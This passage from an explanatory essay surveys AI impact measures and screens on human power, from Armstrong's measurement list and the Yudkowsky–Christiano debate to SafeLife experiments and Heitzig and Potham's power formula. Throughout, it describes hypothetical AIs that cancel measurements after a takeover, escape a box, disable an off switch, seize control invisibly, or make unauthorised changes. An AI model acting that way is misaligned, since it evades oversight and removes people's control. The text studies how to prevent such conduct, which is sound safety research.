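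Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Armstrong thanks for help with the post, replied with a short calculation. If the task score lies between 0 and 1, doing nothing always scores at least 0, because it incurs no penalty. The AI will therefore never choose a plan whose expected penalty is above 1. If massive nanotechnology reliably incurs a penalty above 1, and some useful plan raises the task score by more than its penalty, the AI will prefer the useful plan.

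The argument is valid, but it assumes that the penalty for nanotechnology is high, and Yudkowsky's point was that the AI would use nanotechnology to lower the penalty. An example with invented figures shows where the two arguments differ.

| Plan | Task score | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make a few paperclips | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Hold the world on course, and the cells register the machinery | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
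| Hold the world on course, and the cells miss the machinery | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Christiano's reply covers the third plan but not the fourth. The cap limits the benefit of taking over, but if the modest plan has side effects that the AI can cancel, avoiding the penalty becomes a second benefit. In the table, avoiding the penalty is worth 0.15, more than the 0.1 that the takeover adds to the task score.

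Armstrong agreed that the objection works if none of the measurements detects the nanotechnology. He proposed penalising the largest deviation at any moment, so that an AI couldn't seize control first and then return the measurements to normal. Armstrong and Levinstein likewise say that the measurements have to detect the AI's actions before it makes sweeping changes, because once it controls the world it can set them to any value. A commenter pointed out that the world will look very different in a hundred million years just because somebody used the AI, so the largest deviation over all time will always be high. He suggested giving later times less weight. That would keep the penalty usable, but it would also favour plans that do their damage slowly.

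### Butterfly effects

Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that even a transistor switching inside a sealed computer nudges atoms outside it, and these nudges grow until they change the weather. He saw no way for a penalty on change to separate safe plans from dangerous ones if everything the AI does changes the future enormously.

Christiano answered that the penalty compares what the AI believes, not what happens. Suppose a hurricane forms if an odd number of 101 small events occur. The AI controls one of them and is 90 per cent sure about each of the other hundred. Changing its own event always changes whether a hurricane forms, but it changes the AI's probability of a hurricane by only 0.8<sup>100</sup>, or about two parts in ten billion, because its doubts about the other events compound. Weather has vastly more inputs. Armstrong and Levinstein give an everyday example, in which an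 AI tips a close election by serving a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits. They count this as low impact, because any number of small things could have tipped the election.

Yudkowsky replied with a story in which a boxed AI answers a question about a computer program, the answer makes somebody sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI works this out, escapes, and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can. Christiano's answer works against this version, because an AI would need almost perfect knowledge of the atmosphere to trace a sneeze to a hurricane. But another commenter, wedrifid, rewrote the story so that the AI could foresee the effects. In his version, the answer proves a theorem that leads to a new energy technology and then to social upheaval, and refusing to answer also changes history. Yudkowsky endorsed this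 and added a smaller case, in which the answer predictably causes a researcher to break up with a partner and the AI does everything it can to reunite them.

Armstrong replied that an AI which foresees a large deviation will do nothing. Such an AI would be useless for any task whose results matter, and it would do nothing only if cancelling the deviation scored worse than doing nothing. Christiano described a narrower design in which the penalty covers only what happens outside a sealed box for one hour. The operators burn everything in the box except one stored answer, which they read after the hour is up. Yudkowsky asked whether the design's safety came from the impact measure or just from the time limit, the short answer and the burning. Christiano called it a formal way of telling the AI to stay in its box. He had argued for it mainly to show that butterfly effects were no obstacle, and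 he was more doubtful than Armstrong that anyone could define low impact for an AI doing general work.

Christiano was therefore right about effects that nobody can foresee. Estimating the probabilities separately also deals with a worry in Yudkowsky's 2016 Arbital article *Low impact*, that an AI already disturbing the weather might as well send a hurricane somewhere useful. Aiming the hurricane at Florida raises its probability there from 0.3 to nearly 1, which raises the penalty. Yudkowsky also asks whether an AI could release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. If the list included total deaths, the AI would be penalized for this, though not for harms it has no idea about.

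Yudkowsky's objection still applies to effects that the AI can foresee and cancel. Arbital gives the example of an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the annual death rate unchanged.

### From change to loss of power

Christiano later said, in a passage that appears in TurnTrout's *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, that people need low impact if they have decided not to transform the world with AI and are mainly afraid of doing it by accident. He thinks this situation is unlikely. If people want to use AI to change a great deal, a limit on all change will block much of what they want, but a limit on losses of human power need not.

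But a list of measurements built to detect change is badly suited to detecting such losses. If a person was already going to set the four-level heater to 2, an AI that locks the dial there changes neither the temperature nor the electricity bill, yet it reduces the person's power from 2 bits to 0. The same could happen to a country if its AI systems quietly took over the central bank and kept interest rates exactly where the bank would have put them. The takeover would not affect GDP, sewage volumes or circus tickets. People would lose the ability to change them, but the measurements would show this only if somebody tried.

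People do sometimes try to use a power, so the penalty for removing it may not be exactly zero. If people would use a veto with probability 0.001, disabling it moves at most 0.001 of probability from some cells to others, which adds at most 0.002 to a sum whose maximum is 2. Removing a power that people rarely use therefore adds very little to the penalty, however much depends on that power.

Adding more measurements of the same kind doesn't help much. Armstrong hoped that any large misbehaviour would affect ordinary quantities, as building a billion machines would. But taking away someone's control may require only a changed password or a clause in a contract. The designers can add the password to the list, but the list was supposed to be long and unrelated so that they wouldn't have to make such choices.

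*Low-impact agency*, a review by Naiff and Goel (2023), divides the low-impact problem into choosing a baseline, choosing a measure of impact and relying on a world model. All three parts remain when the target is human power, though they cause different problems.

Measuring an action against inaction can understate its harm. Naiff and Goel repeat the example of a self-driving car entering a bend, where doing nothing means a crash. Compared with a crash, almost any action preserves the passengers' power, so a screen would pass nearly everything. Arbital describes another failure, which it credits to Armstrong. Two AIs have the same task, and each would finish it if the other stopped. Neither AI's inaction would change the outcome, so each calculates that it has no impact. Two AIs that together take a decision away from a committee could each pass a power screen for the same reason.

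The difficulty with the measure is deciding which differences count. Physical size doesn't show which ones matter. Naiff and Goel cite Armstrong's later argument that an AI which slightly disturbs the Earth's orbit moves so much mass over a billion years that killing everyone would be a trivial change by comparison. In a 2019 answer in the forum thread *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Krakovna ranks this kind of problem first among her concerns, because air currents and the positions of molecules would outweigh everything people care about. She notes that a coarser view of the world helps, since an agent can't count molecules it can't see. Focusing on human power gives the designer a reason to ignore most of the physics, but the designer still has to decide what to keep. Two later impact measures, attainable utility and reachability, compare what the AI can still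 achieve rather than what people can.

Naiff and Goel also suggest counting an action as impactful if it is impactful to any human. Applied to power, this rule would stop a manager's gain from cancelling out a colleague's loss. It would also produce many false alarms, because almost any way of allocating scarce rooms leaves somebody with fewer options.

Naiff and Goel think the world model is the part researchers have neglected most. An AI that calculates its own penalty has a reason to alter its model until its plans look harmless. Armstrong and Levinstein mention the counterargument that an AI committed to low impact would want its future versions to share that commitment, but they don't find it fully reassuring. Keeping the screen's model out of the planner's control would reduce the danger of tampering.

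Even a genuine improvement in the model can change the results. Christiano's answer about butterfly effects depends on the AI being unable to foresee them, so as the AI gets better at prediction, it foresees more of its side effects and the penalty for the same action rises. For losses of power, better prediction could instead make the penalty too low. The more confidently a model predicts that nobody will use a veto, the less its predicted readings change when the veto is disabled.

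## SafeLife, where one number summarised a game world

Armstrong discussed his list of measurements only in the abstract. From 2018 onwards, other researchers tested impact measures on working agents. These measures count what an agent could still do, so they can register a lost option even if nobody was going to use it. In 2020, one of them reduced damage in a large, chaotic game, even though it relied on a single-number summary of the game. This is the strongest experimental sign that a very coarse summary can be enough.

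### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure damage by the states that an agent can no longer reach. Let *R*(*x*; *s*) be how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *s*. In the simplest version, this is the highest probability of ever getting there. If the agent is in state *x* and would have been in state *b* under the baseline, the relative reachability penalty is

*d*(*x*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ<sub>*s*</sub> max(*R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*x*; *s*), 0),

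where |*S*| is the number of states. Because no term can fall below zero, newly reachable states can't make up for lost ones.

The worked example has two vases and four states, one for each combination of broken and intact. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all four states. After breaking one vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 1/2. After breaking both, it can reach only one, so the penalty is 3/4. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the start, already gives the maximum penalty for breaking the first vase, so the agent has no reason to spare the second.

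Relative reachability also detects when an action replaces one option with another. In the heater example, action C left the number of options unchanged, but relative reachability would show a loss because the person can no longer reach level 0. Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment, like the number of options, could stay the same if an agent replaced the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase.

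In a large world an agent may never reach exactly the same state twice, so they also define a version that gives credit for similar states. The designer supplies a distance δ between states, and getting within δ of a target counts as e<sup>−δ</sup> of reaching it, which is 0.37 for a distance of 1 and 0.05 for a distance of 3. For the person at the heater, we can use the difference in level as the distance. Action A locks out levels 1 and 2, so the exact measure gives a loss of 2/4, or 0.5. But the person can still get within one level of each missing setting, so each counts as a loss of 0.63 instead of 1, and the total falls to 2 × 0.63 / 4, or about 0.32.

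The distance function acts as an abstraction here. If it is zero within a cell and infinite between cells, the measure depends only on which cells someone can reach, so it misses losses within a cell, as the on/off model of the heater did.

The exact measure has to compare every pair of states. A thousand states make a million pairs, which is manageable. But a board of 26 by 26 squares, each either alive or dead, has 2<sup>676</sup> states, or about 10<sup>203</sup>, which is too many for any computer to list. Krakovna and colleagues accept that the exact measure is impractical beyond gridworlds, and suggest using a set of representative states instead. A person or a learning method then has to choose those states.

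### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a small set of goals. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the method. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, each in the form of a reward function, and the agent learns how well it could pursue each of them. *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward it could expect for goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty adds up the changes in these values compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

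Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) − *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, ∅)|

As in Armstrong's design, the agent subtracts a weighted penalty from its task reward, with the weight written here as λ. Turner also divides the penalty by a scaling term so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.

Relative reachability is a special case, with one goal for every state and a penalty only for decreases. The saving comes from using far fewer goals. In one of Turner's small gridworlds, an agent had to reach a target without getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner. Five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent this, though none was chosen to involve crates.

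Turner penalises increases in what the agent can do, as well as decreases, because an agent that escapes being shut down becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. A penalty on decreases alone would not discourage this. In his tests, an agent penalised only for decreases disabled its off switch, while an agent penalised for both left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues saw the same difference in their own tests when the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, but they note that penalising increases can also get in the way of useful changes.

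### A game with things worth not breaking

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test, built on Conway's Game of Life. Each square of a grid is alive or dead. A dead square comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living square survives only if two or three of its neighbours are. These rules let small disturbances spread, so one careless step can ruin a pattern some distance away.

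The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy life in adjacent squares. It also freezes the eight squares around it, so it can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking past. It earns three points for each living cell it adds to a blue target area, one for each red cell it removes and one for reaching the exit. Green patterns don't affect its reward, so damage to them shows whether the agent harms things nobody told it to protect.

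The side-effect score compares where the green cells are at the end of a game with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. It is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one arrangement into the other, plus a fixed penalty for cells that have appeared or vanished. A perfect score is zero, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4. The agent never receives this score during training.

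Some levels also contain spawners, which produce yellow cells at random. Wainwright and Eckersley warned that reachability measures struggle in such levels because nearly every state is unique. They tried penalising agents for each square that differed from its starting state, but this encouraged agents to destroy the spawners. When the penalty's weight was high, agents also tended to do nothing.

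### From 625 squares to one number

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network produced without help from the designers. Training had four stages.

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps and records what it sees, a window of 25 by 25 squares centred on itself.
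2. An autoencoder learns to compress each view into one number. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct the original from the compressed version.
3. The agent treats this number as a reward and spends a million steps learning how much of it each action would let it collect.
4. The agent trains on the real task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for any action that changes how much of the number it could collect. The weight of the penalty rises gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

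Suppose the agent could collect 10 units of the number after doing nothing, but only 6 after destroying a green pattern. At a weight of 0.1, the agent loses 0.4 points for destroying the pattern. It would lose no points if the pattern made no difference to how much it could collect.

The main comparison was with an agent that had no penalty but used the same learning method, proximal policy optimisation. A second unpenalised agent used an older method, deep Q-learning. A third agent was penalised for squares that differed from their starting state, much like the penalty Wainwright and Eckersley had tried. The fourth used attainable utility preservation without the autoencoder. Its auxiliary goal was a random projection, a randomly weighted sum of the squares in a reduced image. The table compares the agent that used the autoencoder with the main unpenalised agent.

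| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, static level | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns, static level with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, level with spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells, static level | About 75% | About the same |

In the static levels, the simple penalty on changed squares matched the one-number method on side effects in the first task and beat it in the second and fourth, though it earned less reward in all three. Its good side-effect scores are unsurprising, because when nothing moves by itself, a count of changed squares is close to what the side-effect score measures. In the task with spawners, the agent using this penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing. The one-number method has its clearest advantage in this task, which is also the most like the real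 world, where things change whether or not an AI acts.

The random projection did almost as well there, removing 48 per cent of the side effects with about the same reward as the autoencoder version. It achieved little in the other tasks.

The 27.8 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks. In separate runs on the same task with the default settings, the penalised agent caused just over half as many side effects as the unpenalised one. Results also varied with the batch of levels, and Turner and colleagues tested the agents on their training levels.

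### More detail usually meant more damage

Turner and colleagues also tried summaries of 4, 16 and 64 numbers, with batches of 8, 16 or 32 levels and with a new level for every game. For most batch sizes, larger summaries were associated with more side effects. A larger summary succeeded most clearly when every game used a new level, where 16 numbers greatly reduced side effects without reducing reward. For every batch size, even the worst summary led to fewer side effects than no penalty.

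Agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than an agent with one, whereas in the earlier gridworlds more goals had meant fewer side effects. Raising the final weight of the penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely.

They attribute the results with the larger summaries to agents finding it harder to learn goals based on them, and the training curves support this. If the agent poorly estimates how well it could pursue the auxiliary goal, the penalty becomes noisy and protects very little. So the experiment doesn't show that detail is harmful in itself, and an agent with more training might make good use of it.

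One number may sometimes be too few, however. When the agent used a one-number summary, its reward fell as the levels became more varied, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder could no longer represent them all. The best size for a summary probably depends on how varied the world is and how much training data there is. A model of a society would have to represent far more variety than a model of SafeLife, with far fewer chances to learn from random exploration.

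### Why one number might be enough

Turner and colleagues suspect that an action that makes one goal harder to achieve tends to make others harder too. For example, Turner's thesis notes that reading it takes time that could be spent learning woodworking, and that someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly. If most damage makes most goals harder to achieve, measuring the effect on a single goal can indicate the effect on the rest, even if that goal has nothing to do with what anyone wants. Turner points out that if goals were unrelated, designers would need an enormous number of random goals to get one resembling the right one, yet five were enough.

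This argument works much better for broad losses than for narrow ones. If an action makes 90 out of a hundred possible goals harder, a goal chosen at random has a 90 per cent chance of showing the loss. If an action affects only two of the hundred, one random goal has a 2 per cent chance of showing it, and the chance that at least one of five will show it is about 10 per cent. Losing all use of a building is a broad loss, while losing the only meeting room with step-free access is a narrow one for the office as a whole, however serious it is for the colleague who needs it.

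The SafeLife results fit the correlation argument only in part. If correlation fully explained them, the random projection should have worked about as well as the autoencoder in every task, and extra goals should have made the gauge more reliable. Turner and colleagues also suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn its task, since it learned faster with the penalty. In the level with spawners, its games were a third shorter, so some of the reduction in damage may have come from having less time to cause it.

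They do prove one useful result about actions that are easy to undo. Suppose an agent can reliably get from either of two states to the other within *k* steps. For any goal with rewards between 0 and 1, the values attainable from the two states differ by at most

(1 − γ<sup>*k*</sup>) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. With the value of γ used in SafeLife, 0.97, and *k* = 5, the limit is about 4.7 out of a possible 33.3. An agent can therefore move a crate that it could easily put back without a large penalty, whatever the auxiliary goal. There is no matching result for irreversible actions, because the auxiliary goal may not depend on what they destroy. In the terms of a screen, the theorem limits false alarms but not false negatives.

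Turner and colleagues note that the auxiliary goal came from reduced images, while all other learning used the game's full internal state. The network that predicted how well the agent could pursue the goal therefore seems to have received much more than one number as input. In the off-switch example, stopping the AI was an equally coarse goal, but the model still had to record whether the switch was connected. SafeLife is evidence that a coarse goal can be enough when the model that predicts it is detailed, but much weaker evidence that the model can be coarse too.

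### What would change in a power screen

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, and that it adjusts the agent's reward rather than vetoing actions. The largest gap is that the method doesn't protect people's options. If an AI locked the heater and kept the key, it could still set any level, so its penalty could be close to zero even though the person had lost all control. Measures of people's own power, such as Heitzig and Potham's, avoid this problem but need a model of the people.

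Turning the penalty into a screen would also make some of its errors more harmful. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it left the door open, the wind would knock over a vase. A common way of predicting delayed effects assumes that the agent does nothing after its next action, so opening the door counts as breaking the vase, even if the agent always closes the door behind it. A penalty makes the trip less attractive, but a strict screen would forbid it. The paper suggests predicting what the agent would actually do next, but a screen that did this would rely on a forecast of the behaviour it is supposed to check.

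Lindner and colleagues also give an example where a single number fails. An AI runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the total mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. No weight on the penalty solves this, because a high weight shuts down the plant and a lower one risks releasing poison. They also warn that an advanced system might improve its predictions by changing the features it uses to describe the world, and the designers would then lose control over how coarse those features are.

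SafeLife didn't test any of this against an adversary. Its agents learned by trial and error and gained from damaging green patterns only when the patterns were in the way. A planner that compares thousands of actions is more likely to find one that does damage without changing the number, as a game-playing agent later found and exploited errors in its learned model.

### From game worlds to language models

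Researchers have since adapted these measures to much larger systems, usually by replacing the learned values with something easier to obtain. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) calculates a penalty by comparing the values of imagined situations, again using doing nothing at each step as the baseline. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses an agent's own power to measure its capability without setting it a particular goal, and warns that optimising for this measure could encourage agents to game it.

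The closest successor to the SafeLife method is in Overman and Bayati (2026), *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They identify three limits of the original. It requires the best attainable value for every auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to choose the weight, and it guarantees nothing about how often harm occurs. Their version asks several weaker models, called overseers, to score each possible action and a cautious baseline. The penalty is the sum of the differences between the scores. After every step, the weight changes according to what happened:

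λ<sub>*t*+1</sub> = λ<sub>*t*</sub> + η(ℓ<sub>*t*</sub> − α)

Here ℓ<sub>*t*</sub> is the harm observed, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The agent becomes more cautious after a violation and less cautious after a safe step.

They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with unethical choices labelled by people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, overseen by five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, one of which was assigned to protect autonomy. In one game, with a target of 15 per cent, violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent while the reward stayed about the same, at 55.5 compared with 54.0. A target of 5 per cent reduced violations to 6.2 per cent but lowered the reward to 39.5. The method also kept harm close to the target in a test with a coding agent instructed to misbehave.

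If no action is worth more than *B* above the baseline, and every harmful action changes the overseers' scores by at least κ in total, then a weight of *B*/κ prevents all harm. The necessary weight grows without limit as κ approaches zero. If the overseers give a harmful action the same scores as the baseline, no weight is high enough. Armstrong's list had the same problem with a takeover that disturbed none of its measurements. Overman and Bayati also say that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It corrects the weight after harm has been observed, which may be too late if the harm is people losing control of the system.

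*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses the measure in one of an agent's five objectives. In order of priority, these are: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, limiting its impact and doing its task. The impact objective extends attainable utility preservation to agents that can't observe everything, by comparing what they expect before and after an action. The objectives are weighted so that the bounded task reward can't outweigh a violation of the safety objectives, which brings the design closer to a screen. The off switch also has its own objective, so its protection doesn't depend on whether losing it happens to affect a random goal. But the guarantees weaken as errors in the learned objectives grow. Nayebi says the work still needs to be extended from chats of about 4,000 tokens, or a few thousand words, to agents that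 use tools for hours.

Such agents still cause many side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 simulated office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 12.8 per cent among runs that achieved their goal, so finishing the job was little evidence of having done it carefully. The benchmark detects these changes by specifying what the user has authorised in each task, which a general-purpose summary wouldn't include in such detail. *HarvestBench* (2026), which describes itself as part of the same line of research as SafeLife, measures how much language models will give up to avoid killing animals. Every model it tested ran over wild animals more often than farm animals, which suggests that a model's own judgement can protect some things much better than others.

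Some developers now screen the actions of language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a screen that blocks hard-to-reverse actions. It also describes a widely used standard that lets a tool's provider label it as read-only or destructive. The labels are only advisory, and they are a very coarse abstraction, with a few yes-or-no answers for everything a tool might do. In the office example, a tool that changes calendar permissions might destroy nothing, and the manager could reverse its effects in seconds, but an assistant could use it to stop everyone else from booking a room.

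## Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham's measure covers what people can still do, whereas attainable utility preservation protects what an AI can still do. Heitzig and Potham proposed the measure in 2025 and rebuilt it from axioms in August 2026. An AI calculates it from a world model and a model of how people would behave if they had a given goal. They mainly want AI systems to increase it, but they also describe how to use it as a limit, which is close to a screen.

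### The chance of attaining one goal

A goal here is a set of states, such as all the states in which someone has a cup of tea. For each goal on a list, the AI estimates how likely a person would be to attain it if they were pursuing it. This is the person's capability, *C*(*s*, *g*), for goal *g* in state *s*, and the calculation works backwards from the end of the model:

- If the goal already holds in *s*, then *C*(*s*, *g*) = 1.
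- If *s* is a final state and the goal does not hold, then *C*(*s*, *g*) = 0.
- Otherwise, *C*(*s*, *g*) = γ<sub>h</sub> × the average of *C*(*s′*, *g*) over the possible next states *s′*.

The factor γ<sub>h</sub> lies between 0 and 1 and makes success count for less the longer it takes. The probabilities of the next states depend on the AI's behaviour, on how this person acts when pursuing *g*, and on how everyone else acts, averaged over the goals they might have. Heitzig and Potham's axioms fix only the general shape of this formula. They say they then picked the simplest version.

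### From goals to one person's power

A person's individual power combines their capabilities for all the goals on the list:

*I*(*s*) = log₂ Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *C*(*s*, *g*)<sup>ζ</sup>

The logarithm comes from an axiom that power in two unrelated situations should add up. Under another axiom, adding an unreachable goal to the list changes nothing. A third axiom requires power to increase when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so the exponent ζ, the reliability parameter, has to be above 1. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes then has more power than someone who can choose between two coin tosses.

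Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2, partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person who can choose any of *k* possible outcomes has power log₂ *k*. If chance picks one of the *k* with equal probability, whatever the person does, their power is −log₂ *k*. These figures count only the outcomes. In the full measure, every state must belong to at least one goal, so a person has always attained at least one goal already and their power never falls below zero.

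### A coin toss that the coarse model misses

Suppose someone is standing at a drinks machine with one button for tea and one for coffee, and both always work. The three goals are to be waiting at the machine, to have tea and to have coffee. The person has already attained the first and can be sure of attaining either of the others. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, their power is log₂(1 + 1 + 1), or 1.585 bits.

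An AI now reprograms the machine to ignore the buttons and toss a fair coin. The person's chance of getting the drink they want falls to 1/2, so their power falls by exactly 1 bit, to log₂(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 0.585 bits. A coarser model might have one state for having a drink, whichever drink it is. Its list then has two goals, both of which the person can certainly attain, so their power in that model is log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

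| Who chooses the drink | Power in the detailed model | Power in the coarse model |
|---|---|---|
| The person | 1.585 | 1 |
| The coin | 0.585 | 1 |

The coarse model shows no loss, so the action would pass a screen at any tolerance. Merging the heater's settings could only lower the person's measured power, but merging the drinks raises it after the coin toss, because two outcomes with a half chance each become one certain outcome. So with this measure, a designer can't assume that a coarse model will underestimate power. The problem remains with discounting at γ<sub>h</sub> = 0.9, where power falls from 1.39 to 0.49 bits in the detailed model but stays at 0.86 bits in the coarse one.

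The size of the true loss also depends on what the measure assumes about goals at the start. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the same measure but assume that no goal holds at the start. With that assumption, and ζ still 2, the coin lowers the person's power from 1 bit to −1, a loss of 2 bits. Even with a perfect world model, a screen with a tolerance of 1.5 bits would therefore block the coin with this assumption and pass it without.

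Too much detail can also cause problems. Suppose the machine serves only tea, and a more detailed model distinguishes 100 patterns of foam that occur at random. If each pattern counts as a separate goal, the person can attain each with probability only 1/100. Their power falls from 1 bit to log₂ 1.01, or about 0.014 bits, although their situation hasn't changed. In a footnote to the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham warn that goals consisting of a single state would not behave well when the world model becomes more detailed. The 2026 version's option of making every state a goal would have the same problem. Broader goals, such as having tea with any pattern of foam, solve the problem, but someone has to supply them.

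### Mistakes and limited rationality

The measure is closely related to empowerment in the simplest case, where a fully rational person makes one choice, every outcome is a goal, and ζ = 1. Individual power is then never less than empowerment. This stops being true once people make mistakes, because the measure takes mistakes into account and empowerment doesn't.

Heitzig and Potham illustrate the difference with an AI that decides how many options to offer a person. Each option achieves a different goal, and the person picks the right one *e*<sup>β</sup> times as often as any particular wrong one. The best number of options is about (*e*<sup>β</sup> − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 19 when β = 3 and ζ = 2. The table counts only the outcomes as goals.

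| Options offered | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power, in bits | Empowerment, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 19 | 0.53 | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 1.51 | 6.64 |

Going from 19 options to 100 lowers one measure by 0.89 bits and raises the other by 2.39 bits. People who have tried to change a privacy setting will probably find the first measure more accurate, because extra options can make it harder to find the right one.

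People can also lack power because they don't know what their actions do. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* describes an AI that gives someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. The person's empowerment would be enormous, but the post notes that they wouldn't be particularly empowered in the ordinary sense. The 2025 version of Heitzig and Potham's measure handles a small case of this kind, in which an AI can do task A or task B and a person has two buttons. If the AI commits itself to a clear label for each button, a fully rational person has 1 bit of power. If the AI ignores the person and does one task, they have 0 bits. If the buttons work but have no labels, the person has to guess, and with ζ = 2 their power is −1 bit. The AI can distinguish these cases only if its world model records whether it has made the commitment.

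Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface rewired so that each button produces the result another button used to produce. In their example there are two goals, and before the rewiring the person attains whichever one they pursue 90 per cent of the time. If they keep pressing the same button for each goal afterwards, they never attain the one they pursue. The result still carries 0.9 bits of information about which goal they were pursuing. Empowerment doesn't change either, because the rewired buttons still lead to different results. The loss shows up only in a measure of whether people attain the goals they pursue.

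The two measures often agree when this doesn't happen. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random one-step environments with 50 states each, and ranked the states in each by both measures. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings. They point out that their set-up favours agreement, since every outcome is a goal and no interface is rewired.

### Adding up people

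To combine everyone's power into one figure, Heitzig and Potham use

*P*(*s*) = −log₂ Σ<sub>*h*</sub> 2<sup>−ξ*I*<sub>*h*</sub>(*s*)</sup>,

where *I*<sub>*h*</sub> is the power of person *h*. The terms inside the sum shrink as people gain power, so those with the least power dominate it. This follows from axioms that favour the least powerful. Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one has to increase the total, and adding somebody with unlimited power must not change it. An alternative axiom says that some losses are so severe that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them.

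The most striking result concerns a person's last choice. Taking someone from 1 bit to 0 cannot be made up for by any gain to *k* other people who started with 1 bit each, provided that

*k* ≤ 2<sup>ξ</sup> − 1.

The 2025 version set ξ to 1, which gives *k* = 1 and protects one person from the gains of one other. With three people the protection fails, because raising two of them from 1 bit to more than 2 bits outweighs the third person's loss. Protecting someone from the combined gains of a thousand others requires a ξ of about 10, or about 33 for the rest of humanity.

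A high value creates a different problem for a screen. The table shows how much *P* falls in two cases.

| What happens | Fall in *P* with ξ = 1 | Fall in *P* with ξ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 people with 1 bit each loses it | 0.0014 | 1.02 |
| One of two people falls from 5 bits to 2, while the other keeps 1 | 0.50 | 0.0014 |

A screen based on *P* would miss one person's total loss of choice in a large population if ξ = 1, and would barely detect a large loss by anyone but the least powerful if ξ = 10. Heitzig and Potham designed *P* to guide an AI that distributes power, so it makes sense to give the powerful little weight. A screen would work better if it checked each person separately. A formula in an appendix to the 2026 version could help, because it calculates each person's long-term power before combining the results across people.

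Checking people separately requires a model that represents them separately. If the model merges people into groups to save computation, the measure no longer protects the weakest people within each group. Getting the objective right does seem worthwhile, because in the grid worlds of Yang and colleagues, how often the bystander lost influence depended heavily on the assistant's objective, even when the layout stayed the same. They didn't test this measure, though.

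The list of people also has to be chosen carefully. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit of power each give *P* = 0. If one dies and the model drops them from the list, *P* rises to 1. If the model keeps them on the list with no power, *P* falls to −0.585. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics and with who counts as human when the measure covers very large populations.

### Long-term power as a limit

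The last step adds up the future:

*L*(*s*) = −log₂ E[(Σ<sub>*t*</sub> γ<sub>r</sub><sup>*t*</sup> 2<sup>−η*P*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)</sup>)<sup>ρ</sup>]

Here *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the state *t* steps from now, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The discount factor γ<sub>r</sub> sets how much the AI values later power. A higher η gives more weight to periods when people have little power, and a higher ρ gives more weight to bad possible futures. With ρ = 1, the AI can calculate *L* one step at a time, starting from the last step.

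Heitzig and Potham suggest two simple ways to use *L* as a constraint on an AI that is optimising something else. Either *L* must never fall, or it must never fall below its starting value. They warn that the resulting problem might have no solution. An appendix gives a more exact rule, under which an action is permissible if

E[−2<sup>−*L*(*s′*)</sup>] ≥ −2<sup>−η*P*(*s*)</sup> / (1 − γ<sub>r</sub>).

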